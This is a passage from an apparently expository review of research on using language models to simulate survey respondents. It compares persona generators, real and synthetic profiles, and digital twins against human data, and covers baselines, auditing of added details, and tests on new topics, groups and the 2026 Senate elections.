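When a model chooses what to write about, it tends to return to the same few subjects. *DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counters this with a list of 8,496 attributes, arranged as a tree with branches such as lifestyle, food preference and vegan. A language model extracted the attributes from about 62,000 questions and answers in chatbot conversations where personal information would improve the reply.

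To create a profile, the program takes age, gender, occupation and location from tables. A language model infers the person's values from these, then an attitude to life, then up to three life events, and finally hobbies. The program then picks more attributes from the tree, half of them closely related to those already chosen and half more distant, until there are about 200. The model fills in each value to fit the profile so far.

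The tree therefore controls which subjects a profile covers, but the model still fills in the facts about the person. If the program picks "concern about air quality", nothing ensures that 30 percent of the Parisians will have it. Because each value builds on the previous ones, an early guess can also affect the whole profile.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues simulated 100 people in each of six countries and compared their answers to six questions with those in the World Values Survey. The average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real answers was 0.72, compared with 1.06 for a prompt based on nationality and 0.83 for OpenCharacter, an earlier set of shorter model-written profiles. They did not test a plain list of the same demographics, so it is unclear how much the attributes beyond demographics contributed. A second test, on personality, deserves little weight because the published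 results for Argentina and India are identical for two of the three methods, which suggests a copying error.

### Generators that aim for variety

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) don't leave the most important choices about a person to the model that writes the profile. Given a subject, a language model first proposes two or three scales on which people might differ, such as trust in new technology. In the best versions of their generator, a program then spreads positions evenly across these scales, and a model describes a person for each position. A model that has to describe someone with deep distrust can't easily fall back on an agreeable, average person.

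A system called AlphaEvolve produced the final program by having a language model rewrite the code over 500 rounds and keeping the versions whose characters gave the most varied answers to 40 questionnaires. Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 characters from the best version with 1,000 real people who had taken a personality test. The characters covered 62.9 percent of the range of human results, while NVIDIA's American profiles, which are based on census figures, covered 51.5 percent. A fresh sample of real people covered about 91 percent. Only 2 percent of the characters fell outside the human range, so the program had not produced variety by inventing impossible people.

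The generator also helped find faults in products. In one test, 25 simulated people reacted to an imaginary AI assistant's plan for moving to London. They raised 79 percent of the problems that any tested method found, compared with 54 percent for NVIDIA's profiles. One problem was that a deposit would be due before the first salary arrived. A language model identified and grouped the problems, so real customers might care about different ones.

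### Covering rare people or matching the population

A set of profiles that covers the whole range of people differs from one that matches the population. Suppose 2 percent of Paris residents have no smartphone, and the authority wants to test an app for paying the driving charge. A matched set of 25 profiles has a 40 percent chance of including at least one of these residents. A set designed for coverage might include five, making the test much more likely to reveal their difficulties.

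The same set would give the wrong answer in a poll. If nobody without a smartphone supports the charge and 35 percent of everyone else does, true support is 34 percent, but the set with five residents without smartphones would give 28 percent. Opinion polls and sales forecasts need matching. Coverage is better for finding faults in a product, an AI agent or a draft questionnaire, where one rare user can reveal a serious problem. Digital twins need neither, because the people to simulate are already chosen.

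Paglieri and colleagues suggest aiming for coverage first, then resampling to match the population. This works if a survey provides the true shares. Without that 2 percent figure, the authority would not know how much less weight to give the five residents.

### Does more detail help?

Bai and colleagues argue most strongly for detailed profiles, and describe a "scaling law" in which richer profiles produce more humanlike personalities. They compared how average personality scores change with age in simulated and real people. The distance between the two patterns was 70.25 for ordinary model-written profiles and 63.45 when the prompt told the simulator not to idealise its answers. It fell to 51.21 when the model wrote each profile like a novelist, in at least 2,000 words, and to 23.75 for characters from published literature.

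These four steps don't isolate the effect of more detail, because the second changed only the instructions for answering and the last replaced the model with human authors. The novelistic profiles improved the overall result but made extraversion less accurate, raising the distance for that trait from 21.05 to 30.80. The largest improvement came with the human authors, whose characters presumably include more anxious and difficult people than a chat model would invent.

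Comparing studies by who supplied the detail and what they measured explains much of the disagreement.

| Study | Source of the detail | What the study measured | Effect of more detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | The person, in an interview | That person's survey answers | Better |
| Bai and colleagues, literary characters | Human authors | Personality by age | Much better |
| Ye, Deng and Candogan | A model's inferences from real answers | That person's held-out answers | No detectable change |
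| Kang and colleagues | A base model | Views of political parties | Better |
| Bai and colleagues, novelistic profiles | A chat model | Personality by age | Better overall |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues | A language model | Values in six countries | Better than shorter profiles |
| Kim and Cho | A language model | Use of digital services | Better |
| MetaPersona's life-story comparison | A chat model | Headlines, incomes, AI tools | Worse in six of nine cases |
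| Li and colleagues | Language models | Votes and opinions | Worse |

Detail supplied by real people helped in both studies that used it, while the results for model-written detail are mixed. The subject of the study probably explains some of the remaining difference, since invented hobbies predict subscriptions better than they predict votes.

Some measures also give higher scores to more detailed profiles, whether or not the details are true. Bai and colleagues gave simulated people the same personality test 300 times and found that fuller profiles produced more stable results that were easier to tell apart, but a stereotype could also produce stable, distinct results. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that a chatbot tailored its advice best to profiles with 200 to 250 attributes, as judged by another model. That many attributes give a chatbot plenty to mention about an invented person, but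 they don't make that person representative of real people.

The evidence therefore supports adding true detail, but invented detail needs to be tested on the study's topic. The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to compare true and invented details of the same length for the same people, which none of these studies did.

Invented details are especially risky when they are closely related to the question. In Suchecki and Florès's study, profile attributes explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones, even though the profiles contained no model-written text. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate.

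Accurate profiles don't solve this problem. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete questionnaires about work. The simulated answers varied too little. The best model scored 0.81 for overall similarity to the human data, about the same as a Gaussian copula (0.82), which used no language model.

### How to audit a written profile

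A designer who uses prose profiles can check what the model added. A second model, or a person, reads the profile without seeing the original attributes and lists every statement in it about the profiled person. The designer then compares that list with the original attributes and marks each item as kept, lost, changed or added.

Suppose a model receives the eight attributes from the census row and writes this:

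"Claire, 46, is married with two children and lives in Seine-et-Marne. She has a vocational certificate and works as a payroll clerk. She drives to the office every morning and dislikes the traffic. At weekends she looks after the neighbourhood garden, and she worries about the air her children breathe."

| Result | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Kept (7) | Female; 46; married; household of 4; vocational certificate; clerical employee; Seine-et-Marne |
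| Lost (1) | 2 cars |
| Changed (0) | |
| Added (7) | Name; the other two household members are her children; works in payroll; drives to work; dislikes traffic; gardens; worries about air quality |

The model added half of the 14 facts in the text. The census row supports none of these additions, though some may be reasonable guesses. For a study of the driving charge, the designer should remove the driving, the traffic and the air quality, and put the two cars back. The garden matters less, and the name may matter if it suggests a social class or ethnic background.

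The designer should count how often each addition appears across the whole set, because a single profile can't show whether the model tends to add certain details. If 600 of 1,000 profiles mention worrying about air quality and a survey puts the share at 30 percent, the model has skewed the set, which sampling from data was meant to prevent. The average number of additions per profile would not reveal this, because it gives seven harmless hobbies more weight than one opinion that could change the study's results.

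The extraction can also miss details. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o list the attributes in their profiles, it found about 51 of roughly 200. They suggest that it merged or overlooked some, and that others are hard to recover from a story. To estimate how much an audit misses, the designer can insert a known fact, such as owning a dog, into 50 profiles. If the extraction finds it in 40 of them, it misses about a fifth of such facts. A count of 600 mentions of air quality would then suggest a true figure of about 750. Opinions that a text only implies are harder to detect than dog ownership, so the true figure could be higher.

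A list of facts also doesn't capture tone. The designer can check for its effect by asking the simulator the same questions twice, once with the plain list and once with the prose. If support for the driving charge differs by 10 points between the two, the writing has changed the result, even if the audit found nothing suspicious.

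## Do real profiles give more accurate answers than synthetic ones?

Before the Paris transport authority pays 1,000 residents for interviews or questionnaires, it should know what it would gain over sampling profiles from tables. The cleanest test is to run the same study twice with the same simulator, once with real profiles and once with synthetic ones, and compare both sets of answers with those of real people. Researchers have rarely done this. In most comparisons, the real profiles are also longer than the synthetic ones or cover different subjects, so it is hard to tell whether any difference in accuracy comes from using real profiles.

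### 471 real people and 471 sampled ones

Weatherhead and colleagues ran the most direct test. They surveyed 473 adults in the UK and the US, and built real profiles from the 471 who had completed all the necessary questionnaires. Each profile gave the person's demographics, five personality traits and enjoyment of demanding thought. It also gave a level from 0 to 4 for *cognitive reflection*, the tendency to question one's first answer. For the synthetic profiles, the researchers fitted a Gaussian copula to the same people's scores, used it to generate 5,000 invented people, and picked 471 of them. They wrote each set in two versions, one giving the traits as numbers and the other describing them in words, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer as every person in all four sets.

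The simulated people took two reasoning tests of four questions each. One question was how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The correct answer is none, because a hole is empty, but many people multiply and answer 27 cubic feet. All 1,884 simulated people answered all eight questions correctly, including those with the lowest level of reflection. On the newer test, only 8 percent of the human participants got full marks, and 41 percent of all the participants' answers were the tempting wrong one.

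Measures other than the reasoning tests barely depended on where the profiles came from.

| Average error, lower is better | Real, numbers | Synthetic, numbers | Real, words | Synthetic, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores specified in the profile | 0.534 | 0.555 | 0.612 | 0.629 |
| Correlations between traits | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.072 | 0.096 |
| Behaviour in two written scenarios | 0.309 | 0.319 | 0.324 | 0.327 |

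Real profiles had a slightly lower error in all six like-for-like comparisons. This small advantage may be genuine, since sampling synthetic profiles from a copula loses some detail. But for the scores in the top row, writing the traits as numbers instead of words reduced the error about four times as much as using real profiles did.

The source of the profiles made little difference in the scenarios. In one, participants had to decide whether to take a medicine after seeing a video that contradicted their doctor's advice. Thirty percent of human participants planned to check with regulators, journals or official guidance. Among simulated participants, the share was 78 and 80 percent with the real profiles and 81 percent with both synthetic sets. These simulated results differed by three points at most, but all were about 50 points above the human figure.

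The formula that Argyle and colleagues used for votes shows why better profiles could not have helped on the reasoning tests. If the simulator answers correctly with probability 1 for every profile, its overall accuracy is 1 for any mix of people, because the profiles' shares always add up to 1. Real profiles improve the mix, but the error here was in the simulator's answers.

Weatherhead and colleagues tried several ways to get Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make mistakes. Changing the temperature or removing the earlier part of the conversation made no difference. In a test with 100 profiles at the two lowest levels of reflection, they added a sentence explaining that plausible wrong answers counted as correct role-playing. The model then gave the tempting answer 10 percent of the time. It could therefore make these errors, but a low reflection score in the profile was not enough to produce them.

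A test on one model can show that real profiles sometimes bring almost no benefit, but not that they never help. Every score on the reasoning tests was at the maximum, so those tests could not have revealed a difference between the two kinds of profile. Weatherhead and colleagues later ran three other models, which do make human-like errors, but used only synthetic profiles. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer to 33.3 percent of the questions on the older test, which matches the rate for people after an adjustment for those who had seen the questions before. The source of the profile could matter more with a simulator that responds to the reflection score.

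The synthetic profiles in this study were also about as good as synthetic profiles can be. The study fitted its copula to data from the same people it used as the benchmark, and no language model wrote any of the content. The result supports sampling attributes from good data. It gives little evidence about biographies written by a chat model, or about predicting a particular person's answers, which a synthetic profile can't do because it has no matching person.

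### Real people's film reviews and shopping histories

Many organisations have records that they collected for another purpose. Lee and colleagues tested whether profiles based on such records help to predict how demographic groups answer surveys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the profiles from film reviews, shopping histories or answers to a different survey. It also invented some profiles from its own knowledge alone. The same model then answered as these people on questions from five American surveys. For comparison, it also answered with no profile, with only a country, and with a single fact about the group, such as "You are Male".

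The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers, so lower is better. The first three columns are surveys, the GSS and two from Pew, and the last two are social science experiments. The averages are simple means of the five columns.

| What the simulator receives | GSS | Pew 26 | Pew 29 | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.311 | 0.241 | 0.216 |
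| Country | 0.160 | 0.173 | 0.139 | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| One fact about the group | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.130 | 0.323 | 0.204 | 0.197 |
| Invented profiles | 0.160 | 0.190 | 0.157 | 0.330 | 0.191 | 0.206 |
| Film reviews | 0.169 | 0.197 | 0.176 | 0.315 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| Shopping histories | 0.163 | 0.189 | 0.160 | 0.309 | 0.208 | 0.206 |
| Another survey, best of four | 0.167 | 0.195 | 0.149 | 0.320 | 0.205 | 0.207 |

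Answers were no more accurate on average with profiles based on real shopping histories than with invented ones, and slightly less accurate with profiles based on film reviews. A single fact about the group gave more accurate answers than any of the profiles. The differences are small, and Lee and colleagues ran most conditions only once, so the exact order means little. But there is no sign that basing a profile on a real person in itself improves a simulation.

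Part of the problem was that many profiles were in the wrong group. The language model guessed each person's demographics, and the researchers chose the 30 profiles in each group with the most confident guesses. Even high-confidence guesses based on GSS answers were only 81 percent accurate. For example, a woman who buys her husband's razors and shirts might be included among the 30 men.

When Lee and colleagues assigned people from three of the surveys to groups by their true demographics, the distance fell in all 12 comparisons, by 0.016 on average. The profiles did better than the single fact in six comparisons, up from one. Giving the model the true demographics while it wrote the profiles had mixed results. The researchers noticed that the text then tended to focus on surface attributes instead of the person's interests and habits.

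The best profiles came from the target survey. Lee and colleagues used between 20 and 80 percent of the GSS questions to write profiles and predicted the answers to the rest. With true demographics included, these profiles beat the single fact when they covered at least 40 percent of the questions. The researchers repeated the 80 percent test three times, with different questions each time.

| | Selection 1 | Selection 2 | Selection 3 |
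|---|---|---|---|
| One fact about the group | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.169 |
| Profiles from 80% of the survey | 0.111 | 0.139 | 0.153 |

The profiles reduced the error in every comparison, but only by 5 to 15 percent. The reduction was largest for small groups. The choice of questions mattered more than the choice of profile, since the profiles' score ranged from 0.111 to 0.153 depending on the questions. As with the German panel, such profiles can help fill gaps in an existing survey but can't replace one.

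### More detail for 996 people

Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes an experiment in which researchers at Prolific gradually added detail about the same real people. Prolific, the recruitment site that Toubia and colleagues used, sells access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulations can't replace them.

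The researchers surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics, and an AI system conducted additional interviews. They then tried to reproduce the survey results with simulated people, giving the simulator either no information, only demographics, or demographics and the full interview transcript. As a benchmark, they also asked the model directly how the answers would be distributed, without simulating anyone.

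Simulating 996 people from their demographics produced roughly three times the error of this single direct question. The simulated people mostly gave the answer typical of their group, so the results varied far too little. Adding the interviews halved this loss of variation, but the simulation was still less accurate than the direct question.

Having the simulator give a probability for each option instead of picking one worked better, reducing the error by 35 to 48 percent. If the error started at three times the benchmark's, a reduction of that size would still leave it at 1.6 to 2 times the benchmark's. Statistical adjustment for the make-up of the population could not remove the remaining error, and no method was as accurate as a second sample of people.

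*When Synthetic Users Fail* supports the finding about probabilities without relying on a company that sells human samples. On the GSS, the models' distance from the human distribution was 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 when they gave a distribution. A researcher who only needs to know how a group would answer should try asking for probabilities before paying for richer profiles.

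The Prolific researchers also noticed that the method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at predicting the most popular one. Suppose 45 percent of Paris residents prefer a flat driving charge, 35 percent one that varies by time of day, and 20 percent no charge at all. A simulation in which everyone chooses the flat charge predicts the most popular answer correctly, but its total variation distance from the real answers is 0.55. A company that only reports how often its simulation predicts the most popular answer could be selling one with a similarly inaccurate distribution.

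### Nineteen new studies of digital twins

Group results can be accurate even when the simulator has no useful information about individuals, so they are a poor test of what a real profile adds. Peng and colleagues tested this directly with digital twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants. They invited the participants back for 19 studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and sharing news. In total, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers registered 164 outcomes and their main measures in advance. Many of the studies were new, so their results could not have been in the simulator's training data.

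For each outcome, they compared the person's answer with the twin's. They then repeated the exercise with less information in the profile.

| Profile | Accuracy | Average correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None; random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

With an empty profile, the language model already achieved most of the improvement over random answers. The full record added only 0.014 to its accuracy, and its advantage over 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The full record improved the correlation more clearly, from 0.145 to 0.197. Peng and colleagues compare the 0.197 correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

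An empty profile contains no information about the person, so its correlation of 0.080 is surprising. The correlation probably comes from experiments in which different people saw different versions of a question. If one version leads both people and the model to give higher answers, the two sets of answers will correlate even though the model can't tell the people apart. Some of the 0.197 correlation for full profiles may come from the same effect.

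The twins' averages were also off, by 0.352 standard deviations for the typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that averaging the answers of 1,784 twins is about as accurate as averaging the answers of ten people. That is useful to a company with no human answers at all, but surveying ten people costs very little.

### How a constant guess can win

The small difference in accuracy between full and empty profiles raises the question of what the accuracy score measures. Suppose four residents rate the driving charge from 0 to 10, and two methods predict their ratings. One method predicts the average human rating for everyone, and the other is a simulator that knows a little about each person. Accuracy is again calculated by dividing the average gap between predicted and actual ratings by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from one.

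| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 | Accuracy | Individual differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' answers | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | | |
| Constant guess | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.90 | None |
| Simulator | 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 0.85 | 20% |

The constant guess misses by 2, 0, 0 and 2 points, an average of 1. The simulator misses by 1, 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.5, so it is less accurate. But the authority could learn only from the simulator that Resident 4 likes the charge more than Resident 1 does.

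To measure this ability, one subtracts the item mean of 6 from every answer. The residents' answers differ from the mean by −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the simulator's by −1, 2, −2 and 1. The squared correlation between these differences is 4² ÷ (8 × 10) = 0.20, so the simulator's answers explain 20 percent of the variation between residents.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) applied both measures to four collections of published simulations. For the constant guess about each person, they used the other participants' average answer to the same question, so that the person's own answer didn't influence it.

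| Data and simulator | Simulator's accuracy (%) | Constant guess (%) | Individual differences the simulator explains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44 |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28 |
| 2016 US election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77 |
| 40 social science experiments, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83 |

The constant guess was more accurate in all four. It also had a higher correlation across questions for each person, a measure some studies use as evidence that a twin resembles the person it models. In Peng and colleagues' data, that correlation averaged 0.415 for the constant guess and 0.350 for the twins.

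This explains why two studies of the same twins reached opposite conclusions. Toubia and colleagues found that the twins' accuracy came close to the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins reached 89.0 percent of human consistency, but the constant guess reached 92.6 percent. Peng and colleagues instead computed a correlation across people for each question, which a constant guess can't raise.

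Few study designs would have revealed the problem. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers, and only six compared those answers with the same person's real answers to several questions. None of the six included a constant guess as a baseline.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simulator, because the constant guess uses human answers to the question being tested. If nobody has asked Paris residents about a driving charge, the authority has no average to use. The simulator can help estimate one, since in Peng's studies its averages correlated 0.774 with the human averages across questions. But the result shows that 75 percent accuracy is no evidence that a twin has captured anything about the person it represents.

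The same check is useful for groups. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, asked three leading models to answer questions from ten American and Canadian surveys as members of groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age and income. Using the survey's overall average for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers. Kim and Cho found the same in Korea.

### What richer profiles add

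With the item mean removed, the benefit of a fuller profile becomes clearer. Ahn and colleagues calculated it for Peng's studies, using GPT-4.1 throughout.

| Profile | Individual differences explained |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 2.19% |
| Full record | 4.44% |

The full record doubled the share of differences between people that the simulator could explain, so real answers contain useful information that demographics lack. Chance does not account for the effect. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the explained share never exceeded 0.036 percent. But even with answers to hundreds of questions, the simulator left more than 95 percent of the differences unexplained.

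Low correlations like these are common. In *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, Stojanov (2026) built profiles of people who had completed a questionnaire on 91 psychological constructs. According to Ahn and colleagues, the study's average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.29, depending on the profile.

One possible excuse for the simulator is that people's answers are partly random. If Claire, the payroll clerk, rates the driving charge 8 today and 5 next month for no particular reason, no profile could predict the change. The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 make it possible to estimate how much of the variation is of this kind. Let d be the difference between a person's answer and the item mean, s the part that stays the same, and e the part that changes:

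d₁ = s + e₁,  d₂ = s + e₂

correlation(d₁, d₂) = Var(s) ÷ (Var(s) + Var(e))

The formula assumes that the changing parts are unrelated to each other and to s, and about equally large both times. Across 49 questions, the correlation was 0.612, so about 61 percent of the variation between people was stable over roughly four weeks and 39 percent was noise. A perfect simulator could therefore explain 61 percent. The twins explained 5.28 percent, less than a tenth of that, and random answering can't account for a gap that large.

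Ahn and colleagues then divided the stable part in two. A general tendency to give higher answers than others, such as by approving of most proposals, accounted for only 6.4 percent of the variation. The other part, 54.8 percent of the variation, was specific to particular questions, as when Claire likes most environmental policies but objects to paying for her drive to work.

The twins captured about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58 percent of the question-specific part, so much of it is predictable in principle. Most profiles describe what a person is like in general, which explains less of the difference between people's answers than the question-specific part does.

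### Is the information missing, or does the simulator fail to use it?

A twin could miss a question-specific opinion because the profile contains nothing relevant or because the simulator fails to connect the relevant facts to the question. To gauge how much information the profiles contain, Ahn and colleagues used *ridge regression*, which predicts an answer as a weighted sum of the facts in the profile and penalizes large weights to limit its reliance on chance patterns. They fitted the weights for each question on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest.

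| Individual differences explained | Simulator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies | 4.44% | 9.00% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.28% | 15.35% |

The regression explained two to three times as much from the same records, so the simulator missed some of the available information. But the regression had the important advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same question. It could learn from those answers, for example, that people with high financial literacy tend to reject a particular offer, whereas the simulator had to infer this without them.

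Even the regression explained only a quarter of the stable variation in Twin-2K-500. It might have missed more complicated patterns, but the result suggests that the records don't contain much of the information needed to explain that variation. A better simulator or a record with more relevant questions could help.

Ahn and colleagues also tested other models and prompts. In Peng's studies, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained between 2.19 and 3.44 percent, all less than GPT-4.1. Telling the simulator to reason step by step did not improve on the original setting either. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may explain more with the same profiles.

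### Training the simulator on human answers

A researcher can *fine-tune* the simulator instead of changing the profile. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples, in this case real people's survey answers. Ahn and colleagues took two models that different groups had fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500 data and compared them with the original models.

| | Peng's studies, before | After | Twin-2K-500, before | After |
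|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-specific differences recovered (percentage points) | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with human averages across questions | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error of the item means (points out of 100) | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

Fine-tuning made every figure in the table worse. It did correct the lack of variety in Peng's studies, raising the spread of the simulated answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. Judged by spread alone, the training would look successful, but most of the added variety did not match the actual differences between people.

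A larger experiment suggests that the models learn about particular studies instead of people in general. Researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5 on 170 social science experiments and kept 40 others for testing. The model explained 7.57 percent of individual differences in the training experiments but only 0.73 percent in the new ones. A different training method raised the figure for new experiments to 1.83 percent, about the same as the 1.77 percent for GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training. Buyers of a fine-tuned simulator should therefore ask for results on studies it wasn't trained on.

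### Profiles that relate to the question

The twins did much better on some subjects than on others. Twin-2K-500 includes ten questions about whether the participant supports particular policies. On these, the simulator recovered question-specific differences worth 13.4 percent of the variation between people, compared with 0.4 percent on the 29 questions outside the policy task. People's answers contained about as much stable, question-specific variation in both sets, so greater consistency on policy questions doesn't explain the gap. Ahn and colleagues can't say whether the profiles contained more facts relevant to policy or the simulator used them better. But the records include political party and ideology, which bear directly on policy views and much less on how someone judges a gamble.

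This may also explain why Park's interviews and Kinzinger and Hartmann's German panel gave far more encouraging results. Many of their test questions were close to subjects the profiles already covered, whereas most of the new questions in Peng's studies had little to do with the old ones.

A designer who pays for real profiles should therefore choose questions related to the study's subject. For the driving charge, a resident's commute and views on parking fees, fuel taxes and air quality would probably be more useful than several hundred answers about personality.

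## Do the results hold for other groups, topics, models and dates?

Suppose the transport authority's simulation closely matches a past survey of Paris residents. The authority will then want to use the simulation for something the survey did not cover, such as a parking fee, the views of suburban car owners or next year's version of the driving charge. The match supports these uses only if the simulation's errors stay about the same when the group, subject or date changes, but the errors often change too.

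### Errors that an average hides

Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*. The twins estimated public opinion poorly overall, and their errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

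Pew Research Center conducts surveys, so it is not a neutral party. In a published interview about AI and polling, it describes asking real people for their views as a core principle of polling. But it has an unusually good standard of comparison because it recruits respondents at random from a list of US home addresses, which avoids most of the bogus respondents that Mercer found in opt-in polls.

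A simulation's population average can be nearly right even when its result for a small group is far off. Suppose 5 percent of Paris residents have a disability that makes public transport difficult, and the simulation overstates their support for the driving charge by 30 points. The figure for the whole population rises by only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. Checking the group separately takes more data than most surveys have. A survey of 1,000 residents would include about 50 people from this group, and the margin of error for their result would be about 14 points, too large to reliably detect a 10-point error in the simulation.

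People with unusual combinations of attributes are even harder to simulate. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) studied stereotyping by simulators and found larger errors for rarer groups such as Black Republicans. A likely reason is that most Black Americans vote Democratic, so "Black" and "Republican" suggest different answers to many questions, and the simulator has seen relatively little text by people who are both.

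Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built digital twins of people in the LISS panel, a repeated survey of the same Dutch households. The twins' accuracy was broadly stable across gender, age group and type of household. This doesn't contradict Pew, because the comparison did not cover political parties or ethnic groups. Accuracy varied much more with how people answered, and was highest for respondents with common patterns of answers and lowest for those with rare ones. A simulation can therefore be equally accurate for men and women, or for young and old, and still be inaccurate for the people in each group whose views are unusual.

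### Subjects that are easier to simulate

The Dutch study is also the best guide to which topics twins can simulate well. Jia and colleagues built profiles from people's panel answers before 2023, then tested the twins on the same people's answers from 2023 and 2024. In one test, twins built from the panel's regular questionnaires, on subjects such as health, work and politics, answered one-off surveys on topical subjects. In the reverse test, twins built from the one-off surveys answered the regular questionnaires. Each test used 500 people and three simulators.

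The table shows the results of the second test with GPT-5.4. The last column gives the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a distance that compares each of two distributions with their average and is 0 when the two are identical.

| What the simulator receives | Answers that match the person's | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
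| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus earlier answers with similar wording | 52.9% | 0.315 |
| The same, plus earlier answers with similar meaning | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The last two rows are alternatives. In both, a program searches the person's record for the earlier answers most relevant to the new questions and adds them to the summary. This fits the profile to the subject of the question without a designer choosing the facts.

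Profiles improved the distributions of answers far more than the predictions of individual answers. The best profile in the table reduced the distance between distributions by 42 percent but raised the share of matching answers by only 5.3 percentage points. Some of the improvement in the distributions may not come from knowledge of the respondents. Without a profile, the simulator receives the same prompt 500 times and tends to give the same answers, so even uninformative background facts could make its answers more varied.

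The simulated distributions were closest to the human ones on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They were less accurate on social integration, and on leisure and personality. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to how much an answer depends on stable attributes and values rather than on lived experience, self-assessment or the details of a situation. For the driving charge, this suggests that simulated answers to "Should drivers pay for the pollution they cause?" deserve more trust than those to "How stressful is your journey to work?"

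The twins also did better on questions with few possible answers and on questions that most people answer alike, partly because guessing the same answer for everyone already scores well on such questions. An authority that validates its simulation on these questions and then uses it for questions that divide people more evenly will get much worse results than it expects.

These results may be slightly optimistic because Jia and colleagues gave priority to people who had answered more questions, so the simulator had more information about them than it would have about a typical panel member. The researchers see the twins as most useful early in a survey, for instance to find out which questions are likely to produce a stable overall pattern and which need human answers.

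Good results on political subjects in the Netherlands may not carry over to other political questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, tried to build the strongest simulation it could and compared it with its own human data. The simulation was off by about 2 points on familiar political questions but by up to 12.8 points on newer ones. Americans have long divided along party lines on the familiar questions, so a simulator could work out most answers from the party in the profile. A new proposal has no such history, so the Paris driving charge would be closer to the newer questions if residents had never debated one before.

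### Elections that had not happened yet

Jia's test answers came after the profiles but before the simulators were released. GPT-5.4 came out well after 2024, so its training data may include events or published survey results from the test period. Testing on answers collected after a model's release avoids this problem.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 provided such a test. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) simulated voters in 14 competitive Senate races. For each state, they drew 1,000 synthetic profiles from a table of 21 million combinations of attributes, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and recent party identification figures. The simulator, GPT-6-sol, gave the probability that each person would vote for each candidate. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared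 them with the averages of human polls from the same day.

| 14 Senate races | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is the *root-mean-square error*. One squares the error in each race, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count for more. The squared figure can be split into the part due to a constant lean and the part due to errors that differ between races:

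typical error² = lean² + spread²

For the simulation, the spread is √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 points, and for the polls it is √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1. The lean therefore accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the squared errors. Removing the lean from both would have brought their errors much closer together, but nobody knew its size before the votes came in.

With only 14 races, a couple of unusual results could change the ranking, and Verasight has a commercial interest in the outcome. Elections should be relatively easy to simulate, because party identification predicts most votes and the profiles included up-to-date human data on it. The errors were largest for the voters whose choices party identification predicts least well: the young, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. The profiles would presumably be less useful for predicting answers to a question about a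 local transport policy than for predicting votes in a Senate race.

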